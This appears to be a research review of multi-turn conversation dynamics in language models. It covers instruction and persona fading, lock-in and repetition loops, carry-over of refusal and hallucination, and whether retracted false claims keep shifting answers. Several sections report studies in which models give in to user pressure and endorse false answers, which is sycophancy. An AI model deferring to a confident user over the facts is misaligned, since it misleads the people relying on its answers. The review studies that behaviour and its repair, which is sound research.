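Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured obedience to explicit instructions in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. They took the instructions from real chats, for example "Don't use any pronouns", and put them in the simulated user's messages. A judge model checked every reply of 11 models. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns:

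| Instructions | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row overstates the fading because the model must follow three instructions in the final turn but only one in the first. Even so, once all three instructions were in place, models did worse if they had received them one at a time than if they had received them together.

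In another condition, the user replaced the instruction every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction, so the decline must depend on what has happened since the instruction arrived. However, accuracy usually fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, possibly because the context by then contained many replies that followed older instructions. Truncation may also have affected some of the results. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could have included the instruction.

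Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, tested models in conversations with changing topics and instructions, ending each conversation once the model had failed three turns in a row. Half of the 150 conversations had ended by about turn 15 for the best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and by about turn 10 for the others. The share of conversations still running would fall even if the instructions' influence never faded, so these numbers can't be read as half-lives of the instructions.

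Consider a hypothetical model whose error rates never change. It fails 12.5 percent of the time after a success and 71 percent of the time after a failure. It would last about 19 turns on average, the same as GPT-5, and half of its conversations would end by turn 14. The 71 percent comes from the study, in which GPT-5 recovered on the next turn after only 29 percent of its failures. GPT-5's failures come in clusters, perhaps because the model imitates its own faulty reply or because a difficult instruction remains in force.

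### Knowing the instruction and following it

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found little fading in a much longer test. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name. The conversations then ran for up to 200 turns, each adding 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. The models retained the facts and rules far better than Ma and Liu expected. But the user often asked for a summary of the session so far, which can repeat the facts, so a model could answer a late question from a recent summary instead of the original statement.

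A model can also recall its persona without acting on it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by several of the same researchers, in which models gave stable answers consistent with their persona when asked directly, but their spontaneous behaviour in conversation moved away from it. Unlike a direct question, an ordinary message about homework doesn't cue the model's attention to the persona description, so the model has to apply the description without being asked.

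The two-persona filter can produce the same split without any loss of memory. The wording of the system prompt is fixed, but the persona writing the current reply can change. In the earlier example with a switching probability of 0.01, the joking persona's probability falls to 1.7 percent after 20 contrary replies. The filter would then predict a joke in about 11 percent of replies, although it could still assign probability 1 to the system prompt having specified the joking persona. If a model works like this, asking it to repeat its instructions is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

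The position of text in the input also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a bug in agent software that drops the system prompt when a session resumes, although the persona is still visible in the earlier conversation. The study concludes that the system prompt is particularly reliable at maintaining the persona, and that without it, whether the persona survives depends on the conversation that follows. But the system prompt isn't always the best place for a correction. In *ContextEcho*, the same identity reminder worked somewhat better in a recent user message than in the system prompt for all four Claude models tested.

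### Does drift level off?

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift reaches an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. They describe the divergence D from their reference model, GPT-4.1, by the recursion

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t .$$

Here g is the systematic change, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. An equilibrium is a level at which D doesn't change on average. If g pulls D back towards a level c in proportion to D's distance from c, then D follows the curve $a\,r^t+c$ without noise or reminders.

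In this recursion, however, the level c is the long-run error rather than the residual floor of a persistence gap. If a system prompt loses only part of its influence, its persistence gap falls to a floor while the error rises to a plateau.

The fitted slopes don't show a gradual approach to a plateau. A slope of b implies r = 1 + b, which gives r = −0.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −0.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. With r close to zero, the divergence at one turn barely predicts the divergence at the next, so the series is mostly scatter around a constant level. For the 8B model with reminders, r is −1.44. Taken literally, this means every deviation would flip its sign and grow by 44 percent per turn, with no stable equilibrium. The slopes are very uncertain because the conversations in this task had only eight turns. However, divergence didn't keep growing over those turns, even as the user asked for more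 and more changes that conflicted with the original instructions.

The recursion also predicts that the effect of a single reminder fades. A reminder of size δ lowers the divergence by δ at first, by δr one turn later and by δr² the turn after that. Only a reminder at every turn lowers the resting level, by δ/(1 − r). With the invented values r = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the effect of one reminder shrinks to 0.016 after five turns, while reminders at every turn lower the resting level by 0.25. Dongre and colleagues used two reminders, so their recursion predicts temporary dips, as the filter does.

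### When to remind, and of what

Leins and colleagues tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest segment on an 18-item questionnaire, where the maximum score of 54 meant the strongest symptoms.

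Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It dropped by roughly 8 points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points per rating, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. The first told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, the second repeated the whole persona description, and the third was a new instruction from a monitoring model about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. They sent the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

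| Reminder | Timing | Typical number | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona" | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona" | After drift | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | After drift | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

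Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it led to more reminders. The reminders' content mattered more than their timing. Even the generic reminder helped somewhat, although it contained no information about the persona, so the models must still have been able to use the original description. For the moderate persona, the generic reminder's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

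The specific correction was by far the most effective, but the comparison favours it. The monitoring model saw the questionnaire items and their scores, and the judges used the same items to measure success, so the persona may have become better at displaying those symptoms without becoming more faithful overall. The target was also the model's own first score, whether or not that score reflected a good portrayal.

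Changes in the score between ratings are more informative about persistence. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points in intervals with a repeated description and fell by an average of 5.2 points in those without one. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep drop in the first interval. The software deleted each repeated description after one reply, so any longer effect had to come from that reply. The persona soon resumed its decline.

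Leins and colleagues also suggest why their persona kept fading while Dongre and colleagues' divergence levelled off. In a retail or airline conversation, the other party's requests can bring up the user's goal again, but a friend who asks about homework never mentions the student's persona.

### How the filter's predictions fare

The filter's prediction about rereading has the most support of the five. Repeated persona descriptions interrupted the decline, and new instructions restored obedience. But the student persona's score recovered only partly and stayed far below its initial value. A filter that treated the repeated description as new evidence would have returned almost to its starting point. However, each rating covered two of the student's replies, and only the first followed a reminder, so the immediate recovery may have been larger than the scores show.

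Reasonable evidence also suggests that the content of later text affects how quickly an injection fades. Conversations of similar length drifted by different amounts depending on their subject, and real coding sessions shifted answers that filler text did not change. But none of these studies measured how quickly the same system prompt fades under neutral text and under contrary text.

The evidence on fixed and changeable matters is mixed. Facts survived 200 turns in Ma and Liu's test, while personas faded within 28 turns in a test by Leins and colleagues, but the two tests used different models, tasks and measures. In Wang's test, planted preferences outlasted persona instructions, as the filter would allow, but false facts did not. Li and colleagues' benchmark contains both facts and characters, so it could be used to compare the two directly within one model, but their main result averages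 over all the types.

None of these studies establishes that a system prompt's effect levels off above zero. The student persona was still weakening when the conversations ended, and without a clean run we don't know what score the models would have given a student with no assigned symptoms. The plateau in *ContextEcho* comes from a coding session whose text keeps arriving, so it can't show how much of an injection's effect remains after the text stops.

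The prediction that large injections saturate is essentially untested. *ContextEcho* found that a 30-token reminder worked as well as a 200-token one on three of four Claude models, but both scored at the top of the scale, so the comparison couldn't reveal a difference. A proper test would follow system prompts of several lengths with the same contrary conversation and count the turns until the model's behaviour changes.

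## Why do some conversations settle into one behaviour and stay there?

A model's reply becomes part of its next input. If an early message makes a joke slightly more likely and the model makes one, that joke stays in the context and makes another more likely in the next reply. By then the original message may have little direct effect.

This loop alone does not lock in a belief. In the two-persona calculation, a filter that samples replies from its own forecast keeps the same belief, on average, when it updates on them. Lock-in requires a further departure from the filter, such as software that always picks the most probable reply or a model that gives its own replies too much weight.

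### From one stable outcome to two

Take the joking and the formal persona again, with joke rates of 60 and 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of a switch before each reply. Suppose the software always picks the more probable kind of reply. That is a joke whenever the joker's probability is above 0.8, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. A joke then adds 1.79 units of evidence for the joker, and a reply without one subtracts 0.81. With f for the discount that a possible switch applies to the old log-odds, the recursion becomes

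$$L_n=f(L_{n-1})+\begin{cases}1.79 & \text{if } f(L_{n-1})>1.39,\\ -0.81 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A run that starts with a probability of 0.85 for the joker jokes every time and settles at 0.998, while a run that starts at 0.75, only 0.64 units lower, never jokes and settles at 0.008. A user who supplies 0.5 units of evidence for the formal persona every turn can't stop the joking run, because each joke more than cancels that evidence. In the ordinary filter, the same amount of contrary evidence overturned a 20-unit injection by the eighth reply.

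Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, analyses a smoother loop, designed for people who do or don't try to repair a misunderstanding. Let $p_n$ be the probability of some behaviour on turn n. The log-odds on the next turn are

$$\ln\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}}=b+G\,p_n .$$

Here b is the log-odds of the behaviour when the previous turn had no chance of showing it, and the gain G is how much the log-odds rise when the previous turn was certain to show it. Litchiowong proves that if G is at most 4, p approaches the same value from every starting point. If G is above 4, there is a range of b for which p has two stable values and an unstable one between them. The threshold is 4 because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities has a slope of at most 1/4, so a small difference between two runs can grow only if G/4 is above 1.

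The table shows the gap between two runs that start at 0.6 and 0.4, with b set so that neither outcome has an advantage.

| Turns | Gap, G = 3 | Gap, G = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

With G = 3, both runs approach 0.5 despite their different openings, so they *converge*. With G = 6, the opening determines whether a run ends at 0.93 or 0.07, and only this case is lock-in. A single conversation that settles into one behaviour fits either case, so an experimenter needs at least two different openings to distinguish them. The drift equilibria of Dongre and colleagues are a form of convergence because they have a single resting level.

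Two stable values also make a change hard to undo. With G = 6, a sustained push that raises b by a little more than 0.4 moves the lower run up to the higher value. When the push ends, the run stays there, and only a similar push in the opposite direction brings it back down. Deleting an instruction may therefore not restore the old behaviour, even if the instruction caused the change.

The formula describes probabilities and omits the randomness of individual replies, which could occasionally move a run from one stable value to the other. Litchiowong's evidence comes from arguments between people online and doesn't establish this formula even for them. A reasoner that treats its own replies as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues recommend, would have a gain of zero.

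*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a similar threshold in a recommendation system with one user and two items, where each click on an item makes further clicks on it more likely. If this reinforcement grows more slowly than the number of clicks, the two items' shares even out, but if it grows faster, one item eventually gets all the clicks.

### Loops that cannot end

In the most literal form of lock-in, a model repeats the same sentence over and over. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measured the log-odds that a model's next token continues the loop after up to 200 copies of the sentence. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and then, for most models, slowly, reaching 6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 18 for Gemma-2-9B. Even at log-odds of 6, the next token has only about a 1-in-400 chance of departing from the loop.

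Common sampling methods can reduce to zero the chance that a model breaks out of a repeated sentence. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90 percent probability. Once the repeated token exceeds 90 percent at every position in the sentence, it is the only token that can be sampled.

Some remedies for repetition fail because their effect is bounded. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token already used. At a setting of 1.0, it left 77 to 100 percent of the repeated passages locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty over the whole context grows each time a passage repeats, and by the last ten repetitions no passage was still locked. Some loops also reached the 3,000-token limit without being locked, because a loop with a small chance of escape can still last that long.

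The air traffic dialogues show a looser version of the same trap. Under the heaviest system prompt, Ghazanfari and colleagues found that similarity to the real controller fell within the first ten turns when models read their own replies, and it did not recover in 36 turns. One model kept replying "Roger" and missed a required handoff. It performed the handoff correctly once the real history was restored, so it could still do the task. Under the three lightest prompts, the models' own replies caused no such drop. That contrast fits a threshold, although the heavy prompt may also have produced more bad replies for the models to copy.

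### How much behaviour carries over from turn to turn?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of carry-over in refusal, hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy (deferring to how confident the user sounds instead of to the facts). For each of three open models and six datasets, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, always picking the most probable token.

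They then fitted a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a behaviour depends only on whether it occurred in the previous turn. Their measure is the trace, the probability that the behaviour repeats if present plus the probability that it stays absent if absent. A trace of 1 means that the previous turn makes no difference. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\text{trace}-1=P(\text{present}\mid\text{present before})-P(\text{present}\mid\text{absent before}).$$

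The excess over 1 is therefore both a persistence gap after one turn and the fraction of the gap that survives each further turn, which gives the half-lives in the table. The last column shows the results when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions. All figures are averages over the three models.

| Behaviour and dataset | Repeats if present | Stays absent | Trace | Half-life (turns) | Trace, shuffled |
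|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 67% | 1.57 | 1.2 | 1.09 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 70% | 1.59 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 55% | 77% | 1.33 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 25% | 89% | 1.14 | 0.4 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 38% | 1.13 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 68% | 1.12 | 0.3 | 1.01 |

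The average trace is 1.31. Refusal carries over most and hallucination least, but even for refusal only about 7 percent of the gap remains after five turns. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, have traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

A fitted chain of this kind can't represent lock-in, because each state can follow the other and every start therefore leads to the same long-run mix, which for SORRY-Bench is about 77 percent refusals. To look for longer memory, Simhi and colleagues compared the chance of a behaviour after k consecutive turns that showed it with the chance when the earliest of those turns did not. In a chain that depends only on the previous turn, this difference is zero for k above 1. The measured difference dropped sharply after k = 1 but was still positive at k = 2 and k = 3, so the half-lives in the table somewhat understate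 the persistence.

### Carry-over or similar questions?

Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to imitate a coherent conversation. As a result, a model that refuses some topics and answers others will refuse in streaks even if its earlier responses don't affect its later ones. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the questions in half of the conversations and 20 percent in the other half, whatever it did before. A refusal is then a sign that the conversation is of the first kind, where another refusal is likely. The trace is 1.58, the same as for the refusal datasets, even though nothing carries over from one response to the next.

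When the researchers shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06, so about four fifths of the apparent carry-over depends on similar questions being next to each other. Simhi and colleagues conclude that an incoherent conversation removes carry-over. But shuffling also breaks up groups of questions that the model treats alike, so the result can't distinguish their explanation from the memoryless one. It does rule out strong carry-over between unrelated questions. The remaining 0.06 is small, but it is better evidence of real carry-over.

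The difference drops after k = 1, which limits the memoryless explanation. In the invented example, it would barely drop, from 0.58 at k = 1 to 0.55 at k = 2, because each extra refusal gives more information about the kind of conversation. If similar questions explain the streaks, they must come in groups of only a few.

Simhi and colleagues ran a more direct control that held the question fixed. Using Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of only 200 questions, they selected questions that appeared both after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The two repeat probabilities added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the dataset, averaging 1.10. Question difficulty can't explain the excess over 1 as easily here. But a question from a group that the model usually refuses will appear more often after a refusal, so some of the confounding remains unless every question has the same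 weight in both conditions. The earlier questions also differ between the conditions, and they could affect the answer regardless of how the model replied to them.

In the same model, between 9 and 33 percent of the repeated questions received both kinds of answer in coherent conversations. The software used no random sampling, so the conversation history almost certainly caused those differences. However, this doesn't show that one instance of a behaviour makes the next more likely.

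Simhi and colleagues also compared the models' average activations with and without each behaviour. The trace was usually higher when the angle between the two averages was larger (a rank correlation of 0.78), and they call this a geometric trap. Shuffling lowered the traces almost to 1 but left the angles about the same, so a large angle alone is not enough to trap a model.

A cleaner test is to replace the model's earlier replies while keeping the questions, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-sum experiment. Larger models were no less susceptible to earlier wrong totals. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns reduced it. The Qwen3 reasoning models they tested were unaffected, though this may not hold for harder tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that a wrong draft in the context pulls current reasoning models towards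 errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt marks the draft as wrong. Extra training and cleaning up the context each helped, but neither restored performance to the level of a fresh start.

Selection can also make conversations look as if they had settled. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) followed nine models through up to eight user challenges after a correct answer. Abrupt changes between the user's messages raised the risk of a first wrong answer, while a large accumulated change was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that models adapt as a conversation goes on, but selection could also lower the risk. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of giving in on each turn if the question is easy and a 40 percent chance if it is hard, with equal numbers of each. The risk among surviving conversations falls from 22.5 percent on the first turn to 8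 percent on the sixth because most of the hard questions have dropped out.

### What models settle into

An *attractor* is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* looked for such states in debates between two copies of the same model. Eight models, most of them small, debated 20 topics from school uniforms to the death penalty, with one copy assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each debate lasted 20 turns, or 10 for Claude Opus 4.5.

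Across all debates, including those between different models, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 between the first and last few turns, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 percent. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended in mutual praise, while GPT-4.1 nano repeated nearly identical paraphrases about responsible citizenship. Claude Haiku increasingly commented on the conversation itself, and in one debate it wrote "I need to gently interrupt this pattern" when such interruptions were already part of its pattern.

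Two checks suggest that these endings come from the models rather than the set-up. The models still moved into different regions when both copies had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar places across three random seeds.

The main separation score is weaker evidence than it appears. It converts each final reply into a list of 384 numbers, then divides the average squared distance between two models' replies by the spread of one model's replies. All eight models score above 1, but any data would, because the numerator always includes the spread in the denominator. Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well labels match clusters, is more informative. It was 0.07 when replies were labelled by model and −0.03 when they were labelled by topic, so the final replies reflect the model more than the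 topic, but different models' replies overlap heavily.

### Did different openings reach the same end?

Full convergence would shrink the differences between a model's debates on different topics. The researchers subtracted what all replies on a topic had in common, then compared the remaining spread at the first and last turns. It shrank for three models, to 60 percent of its initial value for Gemini Flash, 63 percent for GPT-4o mini and 87 percent for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five, with increases ranging from 31 percent for GPT-4.1 nano to 159 percent for Claude Opus. Six models have the same initial spread, presumably because the first turn is the shared opening statement. The comparison is therefore partly between that statement and the models' own writing.

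Most of these models therefore settled into a recognisable style without reaching a common end point. Growing differences between topics don't prove lock-in, though, because debates about zoos and tax rates can diverge even if their openings no longer affect what either model writes.

The assigned roles give a better test because they are injected contexts on the same topic that push in opposite directions. In debates between different models, the researchers asked each participant for its position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral in both roles, and some GPT opposers became supporters, so the role's influence faded. Grok's supporters and opposers came to write alike but kept their separate positions. Style can therefore converge while positions stay the same, so a study that measures only one can't draw conclusions about the other. However, the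 role instructions remained in the system prompt throughout, and they alone may explain why Grok's positions persisted.

The partner also affects the end state. When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24 percent closer than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano, tested with only one partner, moved most. In a chat with a person, the user's messages take the partner's place, so a model may not reach the state it reaches when talking to itself.

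An experimenter could separate lock-in from convergence by giving the same model two openings on one topic, deleting each opening after a few turns and repeating each run with several random seeds. If the final replies differ more between openings than between seeds, the early replies have preserved the opening's influence. If the two differences are equal, the opening no longer affects the replies, even if the model's behaviour has become repetitive.

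## Can a false or outdated statement be withdrawn while it stays in the context?

When a user retracts a false claim, the claim normally stays in the model's input, and the model reads the retraction along with it. A retraction is supposed to cancel the claim's whole contribution in one sentence, whereas opposing examples cancel earlier evidence gradually.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, start from the classical AI principle that withdrawing a statement removes it from the evidence without asserting its opposite. The reasoner then works out the answer again from what remains. For example, suppose the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. If candidate B has both and someone withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice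 because B has the highest score.

In a conversation, a reasoner also knows that someone made the claim and then took it back, and both events can be evidence. Let H mean that the claim is true, A that the user asserted it and W that the user withdrew it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid A,W)}{P(\neg H\mid A,W)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(W\mid A,H)}{P(W\mid A,\neg H)} .$$

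The retraction cancels the claim exactly only if the last two factors multiply to 1. Suppose users assert a claim three times as often when it is true, and those who assert it later withdraw it half as often when it is true. The product is 1.5, so a claim that started at 10 percent probability ends at 14 percent. This residue is rational, because people sometimes withdraw true claims and seldom argue for absurd ones. If users instead withdraw true claims only a fifth as often as false ones, the product is 0.6 and the claim ends at 6 percent. For a claim that started at 0.1 percent, a product of 1.5 adds only 0.05 percentage points. A rational residue should therefore be very small on questions that the model can answer with confidence.

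Models can also react too strongly to a retraction. Park and colleagues tested ten open models on the task with candidates, and before the withdrawal the models chose correctly every time. Afterwards they were right in 93.1 percent of cases where the answer had to change, but only 46.7 percent of those where it should have stayed the same. Some responses seem to have treated a candidate that lost priority as disqualified. Writing out a short chain of reasoning raised accuracy in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same to 74.5 percent. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding 3.2 points on average across four datasets. Two logic benchmarks showed the same imbalance, but a benchmark about tracking people and objects showed the reverse when models answered directly.

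If the withdrawn claim in a test is always false and the answer should always change, a model that overreacts to withdrawals would get full marks. Comparing the model's answers with those from its own clean run avoids this because it reveals both overreaction and underreaction.

### Which repairs restore the clean run?

Shnaidman made this comparison for seven open models, using 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many fields. The user argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer in three messages, moving from "I think the answer might be" to "definitely", and the model answered after each one. In most conditions that kept the history, the user then half-heartedly suggested ignoring the earlier preference, and a final message attempted a repair.

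Seven models and two benchmarks made 14 pairs, and a repair counted as successful for a pair only if it met five criteria. The average probability of the pushed answer had to be within 0.025 of its clean-run value, and accuracy could be at most one point lower than in the clean run. The other three criteria set limits on the probability of the correct answer and on how spread out the model's probabilities were.

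| Repair | What the model received | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Full history and a request to ignore the user's earlier preference | 2 of 14 |
| Retraction | Full history and an admission that the user was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System reset | Full history and a warning in the system prompt | 2 of 14 |
| Self-check | Full history and a request to verify the answer internally | 3 of 14 |
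| Neutral summary | A note that no user claim counts as verified, then the question | 11 of 14 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question, with a note that user claims are excluded | 12 of 14 |
| Truncation | A reset request and the question, without the history | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 of 14 |

Deletion was guaranteed a perfect score because its prompt is identical to the clean run's and the scoring involves no random sampling. The summary and the reconstruction are more informative, but both also delete the user's argument for the wrong answer and add a note. Their few failures can't come from the false claim itself, so the note alone must sometimes shift the probabilities by more than the strict criteria allow.

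The reset also had large partial effects that the counts don't show. On MMLU-Pro, pressure raised the pushed answer's probability from 0.08 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the reset brought it back to 0.34, undoing about 70 percent of the shift. For Mistral-7B, the reset undid only 20 percent. After the reset, the pushed answer's probability was still 0.303 higher than in the clean run, averaged over all pairs (0.18 on TruthfulQA and 0.43 on MMLU-Pro). In one pair, Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, it was 0.058 lower than in the clean run, and the first criterion also counts this as a failure.

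Shnaidman then removed the user's messages one at a time in five pairs where the reset had worked badly. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message, 0.278 without the two strongest, and 0.001 with all of them removed. A single tentative suggestion was therefore enough to produce about 60 percent of the full gap, even though the user had asked the model to ignore it. This resembles the saturation that the filter predicts for large injections, where further insistence adds little.

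Explicit instructions to correct errors also have limited success in other settings. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models received questions they could answer correctly, along with misinformation and an instruction to correct it. They corrected the misinformation 48 percent of the time and still followed it 31 percent of the time.

### What in the history keeps the claim alive?

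In Shnaidman's controls, a neutral history with the same number of turns left a gap of −0.007, so the length of the conversation does not explain the result. When the user pushed the correct answer instead, the models gave it a probability of 0.755 after the reset, so insistence itself does not push models towards errors.

Another possible explanation is that the wrong answers were already fairly probable. To check this, Shnaidman divided the questions into thirds by the probability of the pushed answer in the clean run. In the lowest third, the average probability of that answer rose from 0.0001 to 0.23 after the reset. If every question had changed this much, the odds would have grown by a factor of about 3,000. No plausible assumption about when users retract claims would justify such a large increase.

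Simply mentioning the answer explains more of the effect than Shnaidman's summary suggests. These are the gaps after the same reset request:

| Earlier text about the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | −0.002 |
| A quoted claim, with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the answer | 0.165 |
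| The user's three messages | 0.303 |

A neutral mention of the answer produced more than half of the gap that sustained pressure produced. Even a statement that the answer was wrong made it more probable, though any reasoner who believed the statement should have found the answer less probable. Part of the remaining effect therefore comes from the words being in the context, regardless of the claims made about them.

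The last control tested whether the model was only repeating an option's letter. Shnaidman pressured Qwen2.5-1.5B toward an answer, then shuffled the letters. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the text of the pushed answer 55 percent of the time on TruthfulQA and 60 percent on MMLU-Pro. Without shuffling, it chose that answer 73 and 81 percent of the time, so the letter or its position may have contributed a little.

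These histories contain the model's own wrong answers as well as the user's claims, and Shnaidman could not separate the two. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) provides some evidence on this. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pressured it with up to four messages. They saved the conversation when the model first agreed with the false answer, and from that point ran separate branches with different parts of the history removed. Each branch ended with the same request to disregard earlier claims and answer from the model's own knowledge. The table shows the number of correct answers.

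| History before the final question | Llama 3.2 3B (of 46) | Five models (of 126) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7 | 68 |
| User's last push replaced by neutral text | 9 | 78 |
| Last push and the model's false answer deleted | 20 | 96 |
| All pressure deleted, first correct answer kept | 23 | 95 |
| Nothing | 42 | 114 |

For the Llama model, replacing the user's last message barely helped while the model's own false answer remained. Deleting both helped much more, which suggests that the model's agreement does more to preserve the error than the user's last message does. But the deletion also moves earlier text closer to the final question, which could explain some of the difference.

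Oddly, the fourth row shows that the Llama model did worse with its own correct answer in the context than with no history. The final request to disregard earlier claims may have led it to discard that answer too, much as Park and colleagues' models rejected a candidate along with one reason for choosing it. In a rerun with corrected settings, the counts rose to 16 for the full history and 32 for the first correct answer alone, compared with 41 without history. The order stayed the same, but the difference between 32 and 41 was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

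A withdrawn claim can leave a model uncertain, so a model that fails to answer correctly is not always repeating the claim. With the full history, the five models answered correctly 68 times, endorsed the false answer 20 times, and declined or hedged 36 times.

### Evidence, corrections and the cost of forgetting

Another approach is to keep the history and add evidence. Shnaidman added a block of text labelled as trusted evidence to the reset request. Accuracy rose from 0.368 to 0.929, and the answer the user had pushed had a probability 0.055 lower than in the clean run. But the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, and in the clean run the four models with a published breakdown got only 27 to 76 percent of the questions right, depending on the model and benchmark. The evidence acted as a strong new injection and overrode the old one. The experiment doesn't show that the user's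 claim had stopped influencing the models.

Evidence corrects a model much less often when the user contradicts it. Dutta and colleagues tested 115 cases in which one of three small models had accepted a falsehood. When the user then offered the true answer unsupported, the models gave it in 108 cases. When the user repeated a false answer alongside a verified passage supporting the true one, they answered correctly in only 24. These models seem to follow the latest assertion more than the evidence. Shnaidman's trusted evidence may have worked so well partly because the same message included an instruction to rely on it and not on the user's claims.

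Deleting the history also discards any true corrections in it. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic policy that, when a model changes its answer, runs the question in two fresh contexts, keeps the new result if both answers agree, and otherwise abstains. With two small models, this reduced persistent false answers from 2 to 0 out of 200. It also reduced correct answers after genuine corrections from 163 to 0 out of 200, because the fresh contexts didn't contain the corrections. Shnaidman's summary and reconstruction would have the same problem, since both exclude every user claim.

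### Does a withdrawn claim fade?

How easily a model accepts a falsehood poorly predicts how long the falsehood lasts. In their main experiment, Dutta and colleagues used 1,500 questions. After a model had agreed with the user's false answer, they asked it to set the user's claims aside and answer again. The first column of figures is a share of the questions the model could answer initially, and the other two are shares of the cases where it agreed with the false answer.

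| Model | Accepted the falsehood | Correct with history kept | Correct in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The first two models gave in about equally often, but the DeepSeek model always recovered and the Llama model rarely did. The wording of the final question differed slightly between the last two columns, so small differences between them mean little.

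A model can answer correctly even though its probabilities are still shifted. In a separate run, Dutta and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured the correct answer over false candidates, in log-probability per token. Across 20 conversations with Qwen 3.5 4B, the average was 2.10 before the pressure, −1.51 when the model gave in, 0.57 after the request to set the claims aside, and 2.14 in a fresh context. The request therefore reversed only 58 percent of the drop, although this model usually answers correctly at that stage.

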